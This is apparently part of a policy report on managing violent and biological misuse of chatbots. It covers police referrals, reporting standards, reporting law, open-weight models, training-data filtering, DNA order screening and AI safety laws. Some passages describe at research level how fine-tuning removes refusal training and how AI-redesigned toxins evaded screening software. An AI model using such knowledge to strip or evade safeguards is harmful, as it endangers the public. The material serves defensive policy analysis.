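Individual cases show that referrals can be useful. OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described to ChatGPT how he would kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to the German newspaper *Bild*. A court gave him eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her or owning guns.

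A Brazilian case is less clear. OpenAI passed information to the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI alerted Brazil, where the authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received only the farmer's side of the conversation. If that is true, the complaint is reasonable, because a chatbot can suggest the next turn in a violent story, and investigators would need to read its replies to know whether it did.

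According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic has reported two users to the police within six weeks but has published no threshold for doing so. One of them had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Anthropic had also informed government authorities about the first of its five biological cases. Google's general policy on user data, which is not specific to Gemini, allows the company to give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. The policy doesn't commit Google to reporting.

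Companies can also tell someone other than the police. If a parent and teenager have linked their accounts, OpenAI may notify the parent about the teenager's acute distress. In April it also announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. A parent can lock up a gun or make a doctor's appointment without involving an armed officer. But notifying a parent won't help if the parent is the intended victim or doesn't take the warning seriously.

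### Comparing three standards

Under an imminent-threat standard, a company reports a user only if an attack seems likely very soon. Under a credible-plan standard, it reports someone who seems serious about an attack and has something concrete in mind, such as a place or a weapon, even if the attack may be months away. Under a reasonable-suspicion standard, it reports anyone whose conversations give specific reasons to suspect future violence.

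The first standard might not have led to a report on Van Rootselaar even if a reviewer had correctly predicted her attack. In June 2025 the attack was still eight months away, so the reviewer could have said that it wasn't imminent. A credible-plan standard would probably have led to a report if she discussed a real mall in the way Mother Jones describes. A reasonable-suspicion standard would almost certainly have led to one, because several employees already suspected real violence.

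No company has published the figures needed to compare how many harmless users it would report to the police under each standard. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 ChatGPT users a year would go on to attack somebody.

| Standard | Van Rootselaar's first account | Attackers reported | Harmless users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat | Not reported | 20 | 70 |
| Credible plan | Probably reported | 50 | 850 |
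| Reasonable suspicion | Reported | 80 | 45,000 |

Moving from the first standard to the second means reporting 26 more harmless users for each additional attacker, and moving from the second to the third means reporting almost 1,500 more for each. The exact numbers are not meaningful, but the ratio should rise in roughly this way because dark jokes and violent fiction are much more common than attack plans. The total in the middle row is close to OpenAI's current rate of referrals, though the company's referrals may contain a very different mix of attackers and harmless people.

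Calling the people in the last column "harmless" can also be misleading. According to Mint, the Texas teenager whom OpenAI decided not to report had given ChatGPT a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. He isn't known to have hurt anyone, so a report would count as a false alarm in these statistics. Many parents at that school would still have wanted someone to visit him. OpenAI did report a Tennessee student who appeared to be planning a school shooting, which suggests that its reviewers drew the line between the two cases.

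### Therapists, banks and child-abuse reports

The plaintiffs rely partly on an analogy with therapists. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling his psychologist that he intended to. The psychologist had alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go, but nobody warned Tarasoff. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that when a patient poses a serious danger to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person.

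OpenAI replies that it is not a licensed psychotherapist and shouldn't be held to a psychotherapist's duty, as Field reported in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026). It is right about its legal status, and there are practical differences too. A therapist has met the patient, can ask follow-up questions and treats perhaps a few dozen people. But once several employees have read a user's conversations and debated whether she is dangerous, the company is more like a therapist than a phone company that never listens to calls.

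The Tarasoff duty also works best when there is an identifiable victim to warn. If Van Rootselaar never mentioned the school, OpenAI could not have warned its teachers. Tarasoff is a closer analogy for a separate California suit, in which a woman says ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions. She alleges that OpenAI had previously deactivated his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and failed to warn the people named in his chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

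American banks follow a standard much closer to reasonable suspicion. Above certain amounts, they must report transactions that they have reason to suspect involve crime, and they file millions of these reports a year. The law protects them from lawsuits by the customers they report. This system can tolerate many mistakes because a report usually goes into a government database, and an innocent customer may never learn of it. A report that a teenager is planning a massacre is useful only if somebody acts on it quickly, so a mistake would do much more harm to an innocent teenager. A permanent government database of people's violent fantasies would also be more intrusive than a list of suspicious bank transfers.

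Reports of child sexual abuse material show that chatbot companies can handle reporting on a large scale. American online services must report such material when they become aware of it. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The number of users reported is probably lower, since OpenAI may report the same person several times. The centre reviews the reports before passing them to the police, according to OpenAI.

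Reporting a violent story requires a very different judgment from reporting an abusive image. Abusive images are themselves illegal, and software can recognise copies of known ones, so a reviewer doesn't have to predict what the user will do. A violent story is usually legal, and its importance depends on what the user does next. The review by a specialist centre would still be worth copying, because people trained in threat assessment could discard the weak cases and send the others to the right police force.

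### What the law requires

According to IBTimes UK, US law does not generally require AI companies to report users who seem dangerous, including those who ask about biological weapons or poisons. House members introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in June 2026. How much such a law would help in a case like Tumbler Ridge depends on how it defines an incident. A law that covered only past harm would not have required a report until after the attack in February 2026.

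Existing law may discourage early reports. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, generally stops communication providers from voluntarily disclosing the contents of customers' messages, with an exception for emergencies that involve a risk of death or serious injury. A lawyer who believed that the Act covered ChatGPT would have reason to advise against reporting a user until a threat was imminent. But in the dispute over the logs, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, companies will have more freedom to report a user before there is an emergency.

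The police can also ask for information. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data, and 28 emergency requests. But the police will ask about a user only if they already have a reason to be interested in them.

After the shooting, Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa and said regulation was possible. By late April the country's AI Safety Institute was assessing the company's protocols. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and its interactions with the shooter, opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*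 (2026). The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information, including whether its replies might have influenced behaviour, so even a finding against OpenAI would not create a duty to report users.

### Should reporting be a legal duty?

One argument for a legal duty to report is that companies have reasons not to report users voluntarily. A referral costs money, may attract bad publicity and may push users who value privacy towards a competitor. If every company had to follow the same rule, none would lose customers by being more careful than the others. At present, OpenAI can raise its reporting threshold again without telling anyone. A law could require companies to publish how many reports they make and what happens to them, and could protect companies that report in good faith.

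The most serious objection is that some reports would do harm. OpenAI has said that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. Al-Sibai argues that police checks on people in crisis often make things worse, because most officers have little mental health training. A visit can also be dangerous if officers arrive expecting a mass shooter and find a frightened teenager with a toy gun.

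A badly designed duty to report would increase the number of such visits. The families' American lawyer expects to ask a jury for at least a billion dollars. A company that could lose that much over one missed attack, and nothing over a wrongful visit, would report almost anyone who mentioned a gun. To prevent this, a law could require that a human reviewer find a credible plan before the company reports a user, and could protect companies from liability for careful decisions that turn out to be wrong.

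Companies could report more users than OpenAI does now before police workload became the main problem. If each report took eight hours to investigate, OpenAI's present rate of referrals would occupy about four full-time officers. The loosest standard would produce roughly 45,000 reports, or 360,000 hours of work, which would occupy about 200. The world's police forces could easily supply that many officers, but the reports would not be spread evenly, and so many false alarms could make officers careless.

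A duty to report could also discourage monitoring, because if the law covers only threats that a company knows about, the easiest way to comply is to stop reading conversations. Lawmakers could require monitoring, but then they would be ordering companies to search everyone's private conversations on the government's behalf. A duty that applied in every country would raise another problem, since some governments would treat criticism of their leaders as a violent threat.

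Finally, dangerous users might move to tools that nobody monitors, such as an open-weight model on their own computer. Skilled and patient people probably would, but impulsive or lonely people might not go to the trouble. After OpenAI banned her, Van Rootselaar could have tried other chatbots, and perhaps she did, but she also went back to ChatGPT.

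## Which safeguards work outside the chatbot?

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is probably the most useful safeguard outside the chatbot, because it works the same way whichever model a person used. But it helps only against attacks that need synthetic DNA, and in late 2026 it was still mostly voluntary in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Removing dangerous material from a model's training data also looks promising, but it does much less for a model that can search the web. The new AI safety laws mostly make companies write down their own precautions and follow them.

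### Models that nobody supervises

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer then can't block an answer with a classifier, link suspicious requests to each other, ban the user, call the police or withdraw the downloaded copy.

Users can also remove the refusal training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that at most a few hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment of the model's parameters, have consistently undone existing protections. Even harmless retraining, such as adapting a model to a company's documents, can accidentally weaken these protections.

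Many open-weight models refuse few dangerous requests to begin with. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models on 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Models should refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from the general public and answer the other 144, which are harmless. The most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts.

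Open-weight models trail closed ones much less in ability than in caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used data from 2025, put the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2025, put the gap at four to eight months. The research group Epoch AI has since estimated about four months, though *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* points out that this figure uses a generous definition of catching up.

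All three estimates concern general ability. In hacking, the lag was four to seven months in July 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for biology. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could already outscore most virologists on troubleshooting questions. If the lag in biology is also no more than a year, open-weight models reached o3's level there by about the spring of 2026.

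That alone isn't a disaster, because models of roughly that generation did little to help the novices in the Active Site trial. The lag matters more for the models of 2026, which give better advice. A closed model's safeguards may help for only a few months before a similar model is free to download.

Developers of open-weight models have one good option, which is to attack their own model before releasing it. OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as it could make them and reported that they still fell short of its "High" threshold. This is the right test because nobody can undo an open-weight release. But it only measures what the company's own staff achieved at the time, and later users may have better methods.

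The largest open-weight models need expensive equipment to run, so many people use them through hosting companies, which could add their own filters and monitoring.

### Removing knowledge before training

If a model never learns how to do something dangerous, there is nothing for a jailbreak or retraining to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. Their filter has two stages:

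1. A program looks for words on a list of technical terms. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the training data. About 92 percent of documents passed at this stage.
2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and estimates whether each is really about something dangerous or just ordinary biology. The researchers delete those that score above a threshold.

The second stage is slower, but few documents reach it, so filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that deleted everything the word list caught.

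The researchers then measured what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless by itself. Someone could get 46 percent right by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with an expected 25 percent from random guessing. So the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side.

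The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format, but about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge. The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on some 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training.

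Those models had only about seven billion parameters, and the researchers stopped improving them once the unfiltered one got half of the public questions right. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it had learned. The questions also test factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need.

Later work on specialised biology models, which learn from DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text, is less encouraging. Developers have filtered the sequences of dangerous pathogens out of the training data, but Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may survive anyway and that common techniques can recover it. This doesn't contradict the result for chatbots, because the models and the filters are different, but it does mean that developers should test whether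 filtering worked. Several big developers have said that they filter their training data, but as of 2025 none had published precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can still use a fact it lacks if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary first. A different protection, which scrambles the way a model processes dangerous material, worked better on this test. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, though no combination withstood every attack in the study.

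The researchers suggest that this matters less than it seems, because a person who can give a model the right document could read it themselves. An expert could, but the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study did badly with the internet alone, and a filtered model with a search tool could still help such people find and understand the right paper.

A company with a closed model could train it without dangerous material, keep that material in a separate library, and open the library only to researchers it has vetted. An ordinary user who jailbroke the chatbot would then have less to extract.

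### Screening DNA orders

Several routes to a biological weapon require DNA that somebody has to manufacture. Scientists order it from specialised companies, which build the sequence and post it to them. That gives a company the chance to stop a dangerous order, usually in these steps:

1. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins.
2. If there is a worrying match, a trained employee checks whether it is a real concern or a harmless relative.
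3. The company checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a legitimate reason to want it.
4. It ships the order, or refuses it and may tell the authorities.

Unlike a chatbot company, a DNA supplier ships a physical product to an address and can hold an order for a day. It also has far fewer customers, so staff can review suspicious orders. Order screening also doesn't depend on how the customer learned what to order.

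Most large suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen orders. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to check both sequences and customers, and by a common estimate they account for about 80 percent of the market. The share of attackers stopped may be lower, because a refused customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Some laboratories also own machines that make short pieces of DNA, so they can produce these without ordering from a supplier.

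The best argument for requiring screening by law is that it costs money, so suppliers that skip it can charge less, and a careful attacker would want to buy from those suppliers.

In the United States, screening is still voluntary for most of the industry. A 2024 federal framework directed researchers with government funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days, but the government missed that deadline. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Commerce Department write mandatory screening rules. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) calls the bill the most significant policy development of the period.

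The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter supporting universal screening and record-keeping, but Congress had passed no such law by early November, according to Hindustan Times. The companies are right that screening is among the best understood and least disruptive measures available, though they give up very little by asking for regulation of a different industry.

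Britain has had official screening guidance since 2024, but suppliers don't have to follow it. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July, says ministers will decide within 12 months whether to make the guidance law. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The rules would cover suppliers of risky sequences and manufacturers of the machines that make them, but the European Parliament and the member states have to agree before they take effect.

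Screening also has technical gaps. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI design tools could alter known toxins so that the screening software missed many of them. The team worked only on computers and made none of the toxins. Before publishing, it told the suppliers about the problem and helped write a patch, after which the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. This result is encouraging, but the software will need more patches as design tools improve.

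Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, introduced in autumn 2026 as a proof of concept, hides a watermark in the protein sequences that a design tool produces. The watermark survives when somebody makes the protein, so a supplier or investigator could recognise where the design came from. This helps most with designs from cooperative companies' tools, since other tools may not add a watermark.

Customer checks have the same weakness as trusted access to chatbots, because a real institute would pass them. Screening also does not stop someone who already has the pathogen, or prevent shootings, bombings or most poisonings. Governments can restrict the materials used to make poisons, and the UK government is reviewing how easily people can get plants that contain lethal toxins.

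### What the laws require

Three sets of rules now deal directly with catastrophic misuse of AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to fulfil those duties.

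| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The same, after amendments in 2026 | No number of casualties |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
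| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California requires each large AI developer to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company must then follow its plan, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The law sets no minimum level of safety, so a company could comply with a weak plan, but it does stop companies from quietly dropping their public promises.

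The California definition leaves out information that people can get in much the same form without an AI model. This exclusion is close to the idea of uplift, but it may excuse companies too easily. If a chatbot helped a novice by gathering scattered facts, its developer could argue that each fact was already public.

Lawmakers wrote these rules for a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet, and the thresholds exclude most of the attacks in which chatbots have played a part. The Tumbler Ridge shooting had fewer than 50 victims, and a shooting by a person isn't one of the kinds of incident SB 53 lists anyway.

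The EU's rules go further. A company that signs the EU's code of practice agrees to assess four kinds of severe risk, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable. It must hold back a model that exceeds that level until safeguards reduce the risk enough. The EU's AI Office can question the level the company chooses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused but is still subject to the AI Act.

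The European duties also apply to the most powerful open-weight models, but regulators cannot recall a model that people have already copied. A fine might make the developer more careful with its next model.

Bettelheim and Owens describe growing calls for the federal government to review new models before release, in place of today's voluntary consultations. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, thinks the public needs to know that somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for severe national security risks. Such a review could examine a company's plan as well as check that it has one.

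### Preparing for an outbreak

Britain is also paying for protection that would help after an attack. In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that it calls the first of its kind. The government is contributing £100 million. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* also lists £100 million in computing and model credits from OpenAI and up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support from Anthropic. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research will offer research help and access to their models.

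The contributions cost the companies less than the stated amounts, because the credits are presumably valued at what customers pay rather than what the computation costs to provide. The lab will also depend on two businesses whose products are part of the reason it is needed. This would be a serious conflict of interest if the lab were going to regulate them, but it isn't. AISI tests the models, and it received another £120 million in the same announcement.

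According to Hindustan Times, the lab aims to speed up medical research and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government emphasizes the second aim much less in its description. The lab will start by working on earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* adds that a separate £65 million will go to surveillance and medical countermeasures, and that many details of the lab's work are still to come.

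Early detection could make a large difference to an epidemic, because infected people can spread the disease before doctors identify it. Some British hospitals now read the genetic material in samples from patients with severe lung infections. Across 18 hospital sites, this has cut the average time to a diagnosis to seven hours, from two or three days with standard tests. Doctors don't need to know beforehand which microbe to look for, so the method would be useful against an engineered virus. It would be worth having even if nobody ever attacked, because natural outbreaks are common.

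### How much do several layers add?

No single safeguard is close to sufficient. RAND recommends combining four: limiting access to dangerous capabilities, screening materials, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. Engineers call this defence in depth. An attacker has to get past every safeguard, so several mediocre ones can provide excellent protection if they fail independently.

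Suppose that each layer stops 90 percent of the attackers who reach it. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past n layers is

0.1ⁿ,

so three layers let through one attacker in 1,000.

Now suppose that 5 percent of attackers have some advantage that gets them past every layer. Perhaps they work for a government institute with real credentials. To keep each layer's overall failure rate at 10 percent, the other 95 percent of attackers must get past each layer about 5.3 percent of the time, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10. The share that gets past n layers is then

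0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053ⁿ.

| Layers | Get through if failures are independent | Get through if 5% of attackers beat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

With three layers, 50 attackers in 1,000 now get through instead of one. The fourth layer adds almost no protection. Anyone who tested the layers separately would find that each stops 90 percent of attackers in both cases, and could easily overestimate the combined protection by a factor of 50.

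A chatbot company's refusals, classifiers, monitoring, bans and police reports all depend on the attacker using its service, so none of them stops someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer. DNA screening would still be an obstacle for him. This may be why the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected so much from combining well-guarded models with mandatory screening.

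An institute with real credentials is harder to stop, because trusted access and DNA screening both rely on checking who the customer is. A third identity check would mostly stop the same people as the first two. Money would be better spent on safeguards that don't depend on identity, such as disease surveillance in hospitals or a vaccine that covers a whole family of viruses.

Shootings offer fewer opportunities for safeguards than biological attacks do. The attacker needs no laboratory or unusual supplier, and no equivalent of a vaccine can protect potential victims. Outside the chatbot, the main safeguards are the people who know the attacker and the rules about who can have a gun.
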